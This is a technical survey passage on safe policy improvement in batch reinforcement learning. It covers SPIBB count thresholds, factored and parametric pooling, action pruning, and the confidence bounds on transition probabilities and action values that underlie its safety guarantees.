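With δ = 0.05, an error of 0.1 takes 185 tosses and an error of 0.05 takes 738, so halving the error requires four times as many records. Solving the formula for ε gives a constant times 1/√N. Setting a count threshold amounts to choosing ε in advance, and a low threshold allows a large error. N∧ = 10 corresponds to an error of up to 0.43 in either direction, for a rate between 0 and 1.

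### The same counts as a reason to explore

Count thresholds were first used in reinforcement learning for the opposite purpose, to encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is an algorithm for an agent that can keep interacting with its environment. It first marks every action in every state as unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown action pays the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where that reward continues forever. The agent plans in this model, acts and records what happens. Once an action has been tried enough times in a state, the algorithm marks it as known there, replaces the invented transition with the observed frequencies and plans again. The resulting policy either performs almost optimally in the real environment or soon reaches an unknown action and learns from it. The threshold used in the proof is too large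 to be practical. With 25 states, a horizon of 20 steps, rewards up to 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, it is 8 trillion visits to each state-action pair.

Li and colleagues generalized the principle behind R-MAX and related algorithms into a model of learning called "knows what it knows". A learner in this model may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and the probability that any of its other outputs in a run is inaccurate must stay below δ. Laroche and colleagues place SPIBB in this family, as an algorithm that falls back on the baseline when it is uncertain.

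In Li and colleagues' model, the learner receives a new observation each time it says "I don't know", so its ignorance is temporary. A batch learner, however, gets no new observations, so the value it assigns to an unknown pair never changes. Applied to the three actions with a threshold of 10, R-MAX would give C the value 1 and play it. After six more tries, it would have ten records of C and would probably move on to a better action. A batch learner that gave C the same value would keep playing it forever and earn 0.50.

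### What a count leaves out

A count threshold ignores how much an action's outcomes vary, so it can reject a precise estimate and accept a less precise one. If the outcomes of an action have a standard deviation of 0.1, four records bring the typical error of their average down to 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same precision takes 100 records. A threshold of 10 rejects the first action after four records and accepts the second after ten, when its typical error is still 0.158. Scholl and colleagues chose one of their benchmarks, Wet Chicken, because its randomness varies from place to place. A boat drifts towards a waterfall on a river whose turbulence moves it by up to 3.5 units at one bank and up to 1.1 at the other. Before the boat's position is rounded to whole squares, estimating its average drift equally well at both banks takes about ten times as many records at the more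 turbulent bank. Ignoring the spread does have one advantage, because the spread has to be estimated from the same few records. C's four successes in four tries have an observed spread of zero, so a learner that used that figure would treat its estimate of C as exact.

A count also doesn't reflect how much the values of the possible next states differ. Suppose two actions each have ten records, and each leads to one of two next states with equal probability. The typical error of the estimated probability is 0.158 for both. If one action's next states are worth 5.0 and 5.1, this error shifts the action's estimated value by about 0.015 at γ = 0.95. If the other action's next states are worth 0 and 20, the shift is about 3.

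A pair's count measures how often the baseline reached it, but the risk depends on how often the new policy will. Suppose the baseline went through a certain door in 10 of 1,000 runs and took the same action behind it each time, and the estimate of that action's success rate has a typical error of 0.158. Ignoring discounting, this adds an error of only 0.0016 to the baseline's estimated value, but the full 0.158 to that of a new policy that always goes through the door and takes that action.

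Finally, an action with many records can lead to states with few. If an action with 100 records leads to 25 equally likely states, each state has about four records. The error 1/√N is then 0.1 for the action and about 0.5 one step later. Nadjahi and colleagues' safety proof for Soft-SPIBB assumes that the expected error one step later is always less than 1/γ times the current error, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues used this construction to refute that assumption. With n equally likely next states, the expected error one step later is at least √n times the current error, so two next states are enough to break the assumption for any γ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on randomly generated processes. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset for which it held at every state-action pair.

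RaMDP partly compensates for this because its penalties add up along the new policy's estimated path. Soft-SPIBB's budget applies to one state at a time, so it doesn't have this effect.

### Pooling records through a factored model

Counting visits to each pair separately also wastes information when pairs are similar. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent travels along the edges of a graph, and the cost of an edge is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. After observing a cost of 3 for an edge with features (1, 1, 1) and a cost of 1 for an edge with features (1, 0, 0), the agent knows with certainty that an edge with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, even if its visit count is zero.

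Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, bring this kind of inference to SPIBB. Their states consist of several features, and the model predicts each feature separately, using only the features that influence it. The probability of the next state is the product of these predictions. In their example of three heated rooms, the first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature depends on only two of the three readings. With ten possible readings per room, there are 1,000 states but only 100 combinations of those two readings, so each estimate for the first room uses ten times as many records on average.

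The learner keeps a count for each such component, meaning one feature together with one setting of everything that influences it. Under a rule taken from a factored version of R-MAX, it treats a state-action pair as known only if every component involved has enough records, so the component with the fewest records determines whether the pair is known. If the second room borders both of the others, its temperature depends on all three readings, and pooling does not increase its counts.

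Factored counts can also make a pair known when the dataset doesn't contain it. Ordinary SPIBB can't improve a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, because every alternative has a count of zero. The factored version can use records of the alternative action from other states that share the relevant features. When Simão and Spaan tested such a baseline on a network of eight computers, only the factored algorithms found an improvement.

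Their other main test, also from 2019, was the Taxi problem, which has 500 states and six actions. The table gives results for datasets of 50 trajectories. The last column is the 1 per cent quantile of performance, which 99 per cent of runs exceed.

| Method | Mean, ordinary counts | Mean, factored counts | 1% quantile, ordinary | 1% quantile, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | −16.43 | 5.56 | −27.24 | −4.71 |
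| Πb-SPIBB | −24.36 | −5.94 | −26.54 | −9.72 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | −16.60 | −1.08 | −19.70 | −4.32 |

The baseline's mean was −25.91. Pooling raised performance more than any change of safety method. With the factored model, even the naive learner had a better 1 per cent quantile than Πb-SPIBB, so at this dataset size Πb-SPIBB was still restricting changes to a poor baseline when the risk of performing worse than it had largely passed. With only a few trajectories, the naive learner fell below the baseline, with or without factoring.

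### Parametric SPIBB

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools records from state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, a robot in any cell might move in the chosen direction with probability p and in each of the other three with probability (1−p)/3. A parametric model labels each transition with such a formula. The learner has to know which transitions have the same label, but not the value of p.

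Two pairs belong to the same equivalence class, written [s,a], if their transitions carry the same set of labels. Transitions with the same label from equivalent pairs form a class [s,a,s′]. The estimated probability is then

P̂(s′|s,a) = (sum of N(q,b,q′) over all transitions in [s,a,s′]) / (sum of N(q,b) over all pairs in [s,a])

The threshold applies to the pooled count as well, so a pair is uncertain only if

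sum of N(q,b) over all pairs in [s,a] < N∧

From there on, the algorithm is the same as ordinary SPIBB. A grid of 25 states and four actions has up to 100 pairs, all sharing p. At N∧ = 200, making each pair known separately would take at least 20,000 records, while pooling them takes only 200.

Engelen and colleagues don't pool pairs that share only some labels, because the resulting estimates could contradict each other. For example, data from other pairs could give two different outcomes of the same action a probability of 1 each, which no valid distribution allows. The restriction leaves some usable information unused.

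### Removing pairs without any data

SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probability even for an uncertain action that is obviously bad. Engelen and colleagues therefore remove some actions before looking at the dataset. Their game-based method replaces chance with a player. An antagonistic player always picks the worst possible next state and a cooperative player the best one, which gives every state a lower and an upper value:

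lower(s) = maxₐ minₛ′ [ R(s,a) + γ lower(s′) ]

upper(s) = maxₐ maxₛ′ [ R(s,a) + γ upper(s′) ]

The true value of the best policy lies between the lower and upper values, whatever the probabilities are. If an action's best possible return is below the state's lower value, no optimal policy takes that action, so the learner can delete it. In one example, an action returns about −182 at best, while another guarantees a return of 0.

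This requires the rewards and a list of possible next states, and it works only when the ranges don't overlap. It removes none of the three actions in the running example, because each can succeed or fail.

Their other method uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that decides whether a set of mathematical conditions can hold together, to check whether any parameter values would make an action worth taking. It can rule out some actions that the game-based method cannot. Suppose one action reaches a good state with probability p, and another reaches it only after two steps that each succeed with probability p. The second action's chance is p², which is less than p for every value strictly between 0 and 1, but the game-based method uses only the fact that both actions can succeed and both can fail. The SMT calculation is too slow in practice. For a single pair on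 the 25-state grid, the solver Z3 took six hours to establish that the action had to be kept, and another solver, cvc5, had not finished after 12.

### How much data pooling and pruning save

Engelen and colleagues left the SMT method out of their main comparison and tested pooling and game-based pruning, separately and together, on five benchmarks. They ran every experiment with N∧ = 200 and repeated it with 1,024 random seeds. The baselines were optimal policies made partly random.

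| Benchmark | States | Actions | Parameters | Pooling saved data | Pruning saved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | no | yes |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | yes | no |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | yes | yes |

Pooling reduced the data requirement by a factor of more than 100 in Gridworld and Rock-Paper-Scissors. The Gridworld reduction is about what would be expected with 100 pairs sharing one parameter. Pruning reduced the requirement by a factor of about 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man, and the largest reduction in Taxi came from using both methods.

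In Taxi, Resource Gathering and Rock-Paper-Scissors, some seeds produced policies worse than the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than without it. Engelen and colleagues explain that, with pooling, one unlucky estimate affects every pair in its class. They also write that pooling is guaranteed to perform at least as well as standard SPIBB, but these runs show that this can't be true of every dataset. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 in Rock-Paper-Scissors suppressed the losses and kept the saving.

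They add that every loss stayed within the permitted ζ, which was about 41 in Rock-Paper-Scissors at N∧ = 200 and about 19 at 1,000. This is a very weak test, because any policy would have passed it. The game lasts 20 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, and the opponent plays one move with probability 0.4 and the others with 0.3 each. Every policy therefore averages between −0.1 and 0.1 points a round, so the best and worst policies are only about 4 points apart over a game.

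### When the assumed structure is wrong

Simão and Spaan's method requires knowledge of which features influence which, and parametric SPIBB requires knowing which pairs share their probabilities. An engineer may know this about a machine whose identical parts fail at the same rate. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, Simão and Spaan say that requiring such prior knowledge may be impractical, and they extend a factored algorithm to problems whose structure is unknown in advance.

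Pooling actions that have different success rates causes an error that doesn't show up in the count. Suppose someone wrongly assumes that B and C have the same success rate. Their pooled record is 34 successes in 50 tries, or 0.68, which beats A's 0.60 and easily passes a threshold of 10. The learner then treats B and C as equally good and may put all the probability on C, whose true success rate is 0.50. More data make this worse, because as records accumulate in the same proportions, the pooled rate settles at 0.638 and the evidence that C is better than A appears stronger.

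Leaving a possible next state off the list can cause the learner to prune a good action, and no amount of data will bring that action back. Including a state that can't occur is less harmful because it only widens the range between the lower and upper values, so the learner prunes fewer actions.

### Setting the threshold

The safety theorem for SPIBB requires about two million records per pair to give a useful guarantee, even on the 25-state river. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives tighter bounds for the same rule, but notes that users generally tune the threshold as a hyperparameter. Scholl and colleagues found that the best-performing values were 3 for R-MIN on both of their benchmarks, and 10 and 7 for SPIBB. Simão and Spaan looked for the lowest threshold at which the algorithm remained safe in their tests and found values between 10 and 50. In tasks with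 continuous states, hardly any pair occurs twice, so pseudo-counts, which also draw on the records of similar pairs, replace N.

The theorem still holds with a small threshold, but the loss it permits is very large. On the river, where returns lie between 0 and 80, N∧ = 7 corresponds to a ζ of about 4,300 at δ = 0.05, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible loss. The only remaining support for this threshold is that it worked on some benchmarks, and that may not carry over to another problem.

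Tuning on the dataset itself isn't a way out. A lower threshold always leaves the learner more policies to choose from, so the best of them can only look better in the estimated model. The three actions show where that leads under Πb-SPIBB:

| Threshold N∧ | Uncertain actions | Estimated performance | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | none | 1.000 | 0.5000 |
| 5 to 46 | C | 0.656 | 0.6485 |
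| 47 or more | at least B and C | 0.609 | 0.6035 |

Someone who picked the threshold with the highest estimated performance would choose 4 or less and end up with Basic RL. The experimenters avoided this because they knew the true environment and could measure each policy in it thousands of times. A gas turbine owner with one dataset would need a good simulator or a separate set of records to do the same. Trying several thresholds on those separate records and keeping the one with the highest estimate again favours overestimates, unless the owner divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the attempts.

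## Confidence bounds on transition probabilities

SPIBB's safety theorem requires two million records per state-action pair on the 25-state river. This number comes from a series of inequalities that bound the error in one pair's estimated transition probabilities, extend the bound to all pairs, and convert it into a bound on the error in a policy's value. Each step makes the bound somewhat looser than necessary, and several papers since 2023 have tried to tighten it.

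### The L1 bound for one pair

Suppose the dataset holds N records of action a in state s. The theory measures the total error of the estimated probabilities by the L1 distance:

‖P̂ − P‖₁ = Σₛ′ |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|

This distance is 0 for a perfect estimate and never exceeds 2. Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published a bound on it in 2003. A simple form of their bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of a single observed frequency p̂:

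Pr( p̂ − p ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2Nt²)

Let G be the set of next states whose observed frequency is too high. Both the true and the estimated probabilities add up to 1, so the excess inside G equals the shortfall outside it, and the L1 distance is exactly twice P̂(G) − P(G). Nobody knows beforehand which states will end up in G, so the proof covers every possible set. For any fixed set of states, "the next state lies in this set" is a yes-or-no event. Hoeffding's inequality with t = ε/2 therefore gives a chance of at most exp(−Nε²/2) that its frequency is too high by ε/2. There are 2^|S| sets, two of which (the empty set and the set of all states) allow no error. Adding up the failure probabilities of the others gives

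Pr( ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) exp(−Nε²/2)

With the right-hand side set to δ, the error bound is

ε = √( (2/N) ln((2^|S| − 2)/δ) )

Each additional state doubles the number of sets but adds only 0.69 to its logarithm. The number of records needed for a given precision therefore grows roughly in proportion to |S|.

Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* that the L1 deviation itself scales as √|S|, so the bound's growth with |S| is not just a weakness of the proof. With 100 equally likely next states and 1,000 records, the average L1 distance between the empirical and true distributions is about 0.25, and the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.38. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) tightens the bound by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions and converting that limit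 into one on the L1 distance.

A larger saving is possible when an action rarely leads to most of the states. The randomly generated processes that Scholl and colleagues used as a benchmark have 50 states, but each action leads to only four. A learner given this information could replace 2^50 with 2^4. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer bound the distance without it, using only the observed frequencies, even when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Their bound depends mainly on the half-norm (Σ √P̂(s′))², which acts as an effective number of next states. It equals 25 for 25 equally frequent next states, but only about 6 if one of them accounts for 90 per cent of the records and the others share the rest equally.

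### All pairs at once

A planner uses the estimates for all pairs together, so their bounds must hold together. The union bound guarantees this by splitting δ: the chance that at least one of several statements fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. With |S||A| pairs, each may fail with probability δ/(|S||A|). Laroche and colleagues need the estimated rewards to be accurate as well, and a further factor of 2 leaves room for them:

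e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) )

On Laroche and colleagues' grid of 25 states and four actions, with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6. The 2^|S| sets account for 17.3 of this, and covering 100 pairs instead of one adds only 4.6. The bound becomes informative when it drops below 2, which happens once a pair has 13 records. An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues requires small errors at every pair. It gave no guarantee in any of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, because the largest error bound stayed at 2.

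Splitting δ evenly across n pairs wastes very little. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) observe in *What Are the Odds?* that the errors at different pairs are independent, so each pair can have a failure probability of 1 − (1−δ)^(1/n) instead of δ/n. For 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, this raises the failure probability allowed per pair from 0.000500 to 0.000513.

### Intervals for single transitions

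One can also bound each transition probability separately. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, gives

|P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s,a)) )

where δ_T is the share of δ that goes to this transition. The result is an interval model, in which each transition has a lower and an upper probability. Galesloot and colleagues build their shield from such a model, dividing δ among only the transitions that can occur, which they assume the learner knows.

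The L1 bound defines a ball, and the intervals define a box. On the 25-state grid, if every state can follow every action, the intervals allow an error of up to 2.4/√N in any single probability, and the L1 bound allows up to 3.6/√N. But the intervals allow the 25 errors to total up to 58/√N, while the L1 bound limits the total to 7.2/√N. Intervals therefore suit actions with few possible outcomes. With two next states, the ball and the box coincide, and Weissman's inequality becomes Hoeffding's.

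Much of the recent work on tighter intervals comes from statistical model checking, which uses sampled runs to estimate quantities such as the probability that a system reaches a goal. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses Hoeffding's inequality, as did most tools of its time. Meggendorfer and colleagues object that this inequality holds for any bounded quantity and so is not specific to a count of successes, whose exact distribution is binomial.

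The Clopper–Pearson interval uses that distribution directly. Its upper end is the largest success rate at which the observed number of successes or fewer would have probability at least δ/2, and its lower end is the smallest rate at which the observed number or more would. If five throws of a die produce no ones and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a one between 0 and 0.55, while the Clopper–Pearson interval lowers the upper end to 0.45. Meggendorfer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, which is narrower than Clopper–Pearson for rates near one half but wider near 0 and 1. They reject several textbook intervals, including the uncorrected Wilson interval, because these can miss the true rate with probability greater than δ. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*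 (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments because it is typically narrower than Hoeffding.

The Wilson interval needs fewer records than Hoeffding's inequality, but the relative saving shrinks as the learner splits δ among more transitions. For an observed rate of one half and many records, Hoeffding's inequality needs 2.2 times as many records for the same width at δ = 0.1, but only 1.4 times as many at δ = 0.001. In a process with many transitions, each δ_T is tiny, so the relative saving is smallest in the processes that need the most data.

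Bernstein-type bounds gain most when a transition is rare, because they take the variance into account. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, use a margin of this form:

2√( P̂ ln(|S||A|T/δ) / N ) + 14 ln(|S||A|T/δ) / (3N)

Here T is the number of episodes. The first term is small when P̂ is small, and the second shrinks quickly as records accumulate. For example, suppose a transition occurs in 100 of 10,000 records and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's margin is 0.0136, which is larger than the observed rate of 0.01. Maurer and Pontil's version of the bound, quoted by Scholl and colleagues, gives a margin of 0.0040, and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.012. With few records, the second term dominates, and Maurer and Pontil's margin can be larger than Hoeffding's.

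In the three-action example, success and failure can serve as two next states. The table gives lower bounds that hold simultaneously for all three actions with probability 95 per cent. The bounds split δ = 0.05 over both ends of the three intervals.

| Action | Observed rate | Hoeffding | Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.527 | 0.495 | 0.543 |
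| B | 0.652 | 0.424 | 0.133 | 0.466 |
| C | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0 | 0.302 |

A learner that picks the action with the highest lower bound chooses A in every column and earns 0.60, slightly less than the baseline's 0.6035. It correctly rejects C, but it also rejects B, which has only 46 records. To overtake A at the same observed rate, B would need roughly 150 records under Hoeffding's inequality, or 130 under the tighter Clopper–Pearson interval.

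In their experiments, Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude, partly through better intervals and partly by identifying transitions whose probabilities don't matter. If a policy can move among a group of states indefinitely, it will eventually reach any of them, whatever the exact probabilities. This reasoning applies to the chance of ever reaching a goal. With a discount factor below 1, delay reduces the return, so the probabilities inside the group do matter, and this part of the reduction in samples does not carry over to the returns considered here.

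### Data gathered adaptively

The intervals so far assume that N was fixed before the outcomes were known. Batch data rarely satisfy this exactly, even if the policy that collected them never changed. Suppose an action leaves a state with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays there, and the dataset contains a single run, recorded until it leaves. Only the last of the N records is then a departure, so the observed rate of leaving is 1/N. This rate averages 0.26, more than twice the true probability. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows.

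Confidence intervals can be less reliable when people look at the results before deciding whether to continue sampling. An engineer who tests a setting until its success rate looks convincing will tend to stop after a lucky streak. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. They consider any interval that contains the observed rate and whose maximum width shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√N. They prove that, for some true probability and all small enough δ, the chance that the interval contains the true probability at every count is zero. Someone who keeps sampling will then eventually see an interval that excludes the true probability, and may stop there. They also found that most earlier tools for this kind of model checking used the full δ again at every check, which invalidates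 the tools' proofs of correctness.

One repair applies the union bound over time. It gives the n-th record a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities sum to δ over all n. If the probabilities shrink too fast, the width of the confidence intervals does not approach zero as records accumulate. This happens, for example, when the analyst checks at regular intervals and halves the failure probability each time.

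This repair treats the estimates after 449 and 450 records as if they came from unrelated experiments, although they share 449 records. A confidence sequence uses this overlap. In one version, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against a proposed success rate q. Before each record, the gambler uses the earlier records to assign a probability to each possible outcome. The stake is then multiplied by the probability the gambler gave to the actual outcome, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence keeps every q for which the stake has not reached 1/δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ it contains the true rate at every count.

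For action A alone, with δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed count gives a lower bound of 0.536. A union bound over all counts lowers it to 0.465. A betting-based bound that starts with all success rates equally likely is 0.520, so protection against arbitrary stopping lowers the bound only slightly here. For C, the betting-based bound is 0.316, compared with 0.321 for a fixed count.

In experiments, Kueffner and colleagues' program needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. It also chose where to sample next, which a batch learner cannot do, so only part of that reduction carries over to a fixed dataset. Li and Tsuchiya's learner changes its policy after every episode, and the T inside the logarithm of their bound makes it hold over all T episodes.

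Adaptive data also violate an assumption of SPIBB's proof, that the baseline collected the data, and no confidence interval can fix this. If the controller changed during collection, the records come from several policies, and no single baseline matches them.

### From transition error to value error

To see what an error in the probabilities does to a policy's value, compare the estimated model M̂ with the real environment M. Let ε bound the L1 error at every pair, and also the error in the rewards as a fraction of R_max, the largest absolute reward. Let V_max be the largest absolute value of any state. In one step, the two models can disagree by at most εR_max about the reward and by at most εV_max about the value of the next state. The disagreement can recur at every later step, discounted each time, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). For any policy π,

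|ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π, M)| ≤ ε(R_max + V_max)/(1−γ) ≤ 2εV_max/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1, an L1 error of 0.01 at each state-action pair allows the policy's value to be wrong by 0.4.

Laroche and colleagues replace R_max with the larger V_max because SPIBB's proof groups each well-recorded action with the uncertain ones that follow it, and the combined reward of a group can be as large as V_max. They suspect the factor of 2 is unnecessary but have not proved it. Removing this factor would cut the required number of records to a quarter.

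The safety guarantee applies this inequality twice, once to the new policy π and once to the baseline:

ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ≥ [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)] − 4εV_max/(1−γ)

The term in square brackets is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It cannot be negative, because π is the best policy in M̂ among those that copy the baseline at uncertain pairs, and the baseline itself is one of those. Thanks to the units, ε only has to cover errors estimated from about N∧ records or more. Inserting the error bound for N∧ records gives the largest loss that the theorem permits:

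ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √( (2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

Before the algorithm has run, nobody knows the predicted improvement, so the calculation sets it to zero. Solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

Halving the tolerated loss ζ quadruples the threshold. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25, even if V_max stays the same. Without baseline bootstrapping, the corresponding formula has 8 in place of 32, but every state-action pair in the process must reach the threshold, including pairs whose action the baseline almost never takes.

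Much of the bound's looseness comes from multiplying ε by V_max, which assumes that every next state whose probability is overestimated has the value V_max and every other next state has the value −V_max. For a value function chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of next states. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the error in the value of the next state is then at most 0.086V_max, compared with 0.38V_max from the L1 bound for 100 next states. However, the learner's value function comes from the same data as the probabilities, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Qian and colleagues ask whether the correlation between the estimate and the most damaging value function could yield a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states.

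### Splitting each transition into yes-or-no steps

Wienhöft and colleagues attack the term 2^|S| by rewriting the process so that every action has at most two next states. Suppose an action can lead to k states, s₁ to s_k. In the rewritten process, it leads either to s₁ or to an auxiliary state x₂, which stands for "not s₁". From x₂ the process moves to s₂ or to x₃, and so on down the chain. The step from xᵢ to sᵢ has the probability

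pᵢ / (1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁)

which is the chance of sᵢ given that the earlier states have dropped out. Auxiliary states offer a single action, pay no reward and apply no discount, so every policy has the same value as before. The records change in the same way. A transition to s₃ becomes three records: not s₁, not s₂, and then s₃. The construction adds no information and exists only in the proof. The algorithm still runs on the original data.

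With two next states per action, 2^|S| shrinks to 2² = 4. In return, the number of states grows, to at most |S|²|A|. Replacing |S| by this number outside the exponent turns 2|S||A|2^|S| into 8|S|²|A|², and the threshold becomes

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) × ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ)

It now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number of states. Under the L1 bound, splitting into three next states per action would give the same result, and splitting into more would give a worse one. The old formula is still better if 2^|S| is below 4|S||A|, which happens only in processes with few states and many actions.

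One step of the proof is doubtful. Auxiliary states later in the chain receive fewer records. With 100 equally likely next states, the last auxiliary state receives about 2 per cent of the action's records. Wienhöft and colleagues address this by classing all auxiliary states as uncertain, which makes them part of the unit that begins with the action. But this unit runs through the whole chain and can end in any of the original next states, while the proof applies the L1 bound as if it could end in only two. The smaller threshold may still be sufficient, but this argument doesn't establish that.

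### The beta-function interval

With only two next states, Wienhöft and colleagues can also replace the L1 bound by a Bayesian interval. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every transition probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After k₁ transitions to one state and k₂ to the other, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k₁+1 and k₂+1. The interval that holds all but δ_T of its probability is widest when the records are evenly divided, so they use that width for every pair:

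ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) (1 − 2I⁻¹(N∧/2+1, N∧/2+1)) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

Here I⁻¹(a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability δ_T/2, and δ_T = δ/(|S|²|A|²). N∧ has no closed form, but binary search can find it. The formula reuses the two-successor construction, along with the doubtful step.

The beta interval also differs in what it guarantees. It contains the true probability with probability 1−δ given one dataset, if the prior is right, whereas Hoeffding's and Clopper and Pearson's intervals contain it in a fraction 1−δ of all datasets, whatever its value. After C's four successes in four tries, the updated distribution puts 97.5 per cent of its probability above 0.478, while the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at the same level is 0.398. If C's true rate were 0.45, four successes would occur in 4.1 per cent of datasets, so the beta interval's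 lower end would be too high more often than the nominal 2.5 per cent. Meggendorfer and colleagues, who include Wienhöft, avoid such intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for systems in general.

In the chain, the prior also depends on the order in which the states are listed. A uniform prior at every step gives the next states average probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the first state listed starts out as the most likely. Both problems matter when there are only ten records, but they have little effect after a million.

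### What the formulas require

The table applies the three formulas to a process with |A| = 4, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1. The thresholds are in millions of records per pair.

| States | SPIBB | Two successors | Beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 27 | 22 |

Wienhöft and colleagues describe the first improvement as a factor of 10 for around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of a little under 5. They concede that even the lower thresholds are infeasible. Reaching 16 million records for each of the 400 state-action pairs in the 100-state process would require 6.4 billion records in total.

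Wet Chicken, the river task, needs fewer records because the allowed loss is larger relative to its returns. It has 25 states and five actions, and Scholl and colleagues put V_max at about 20 after centring the returns on zero. For ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, they report a threshold of 1,832,114. Their printed formula omits the square on V_max, and the correct formula gives about 2.07 million. Entering 0.95 for δ in the correct formula gives their figure. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would return the baseline unless the dataset held far more than 10 million observations. The two-successor formula lowers the threshold to 1.18 million, and the beta interval lowers it to 0.87 million.

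Since no benchmark supplies that much data, Wienhöft and colleagues tested their bounds indirectly. They chose a practical threshold for ordinary SPIBB, calculated the ζ it implies, and found the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under their formulas. They then ran the unchanged algorithm with each of the three thresholds, on 1,000 datasets of each size. On the 25-state grid, the version with the beta threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB. On Wet Chicken and Resource Gathering, the amount of data needed also fell roughly in proportion to the threshold.

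A lower threshold lets the policy change sooner, whatever the reason for lowering it, so choosing the same thresholds by trial and error would have produced the same gain. The shared guarantee adds little because, at practical thresholds, it is too loose to rule out any possible loss.

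## Confidence bounds and variance estimates for action values

A planner uses the transition probabilities of a state-action pair only to compute one number, the action value. Bounding that number directly avoids the term 2^|S|, which appears in the earlier formulas because their proof covers every set of next states. The direct bounds need fewer records, but each holds only under its own conditions.

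### Averaging the observed returns

The simplest direct estimate needs no model. Whenever the dataset shows action a in state s, the learner adds up the discounted rewards that followed. If the baseline collected the data, the mean of such a return is the baseline's action value Q(s,a). Let Q̂(s,a) be the average of N independent returns and G_max the largest possible absolute return. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ split over all pairs, then gives

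|Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)| ≤ e_Q(s,a) G_max, with e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/N) ln(2|S||A|/δ) )

On the grid of 25 states and four actions, with δ = 0.05, the logarithm in this bound is 8.3, compared with 25.6 in the bound on transition probabilities. But this bound is tighter mainly because an error in the average return is already an error in the value, while the proof has to multiply an error in the probabilities by 2V_max/(1−γ), or 40V_max at γ = 0.95. However, the bound covers only the baseline's action values, which assume that the baseline is followed after the first action. It doesn't apply to a policy that also acts differently later on.

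Nadjahi and colleagues stated this bound for another estimate, the baseline's action value in the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues object that Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent quantities, and they know of no way to apply it to the model's value, which combines records from many pairs. They therefore use the average return, which can ignore much of the relevant data. Suppose a pair has two records, both leading to a state that the baseline reached 1,000 times overall. The average return uses only two runs, while the model's value uses everything that happened after all 1,000 visits. The average return is therefore often less accurate than the model's value, even though its bound is proven. Scholl and colleagues also replace V_max with G_max, since single returns vary more widely than their averages. For example, an action that returns 1 or −1 with equal probability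 has a value of 0.

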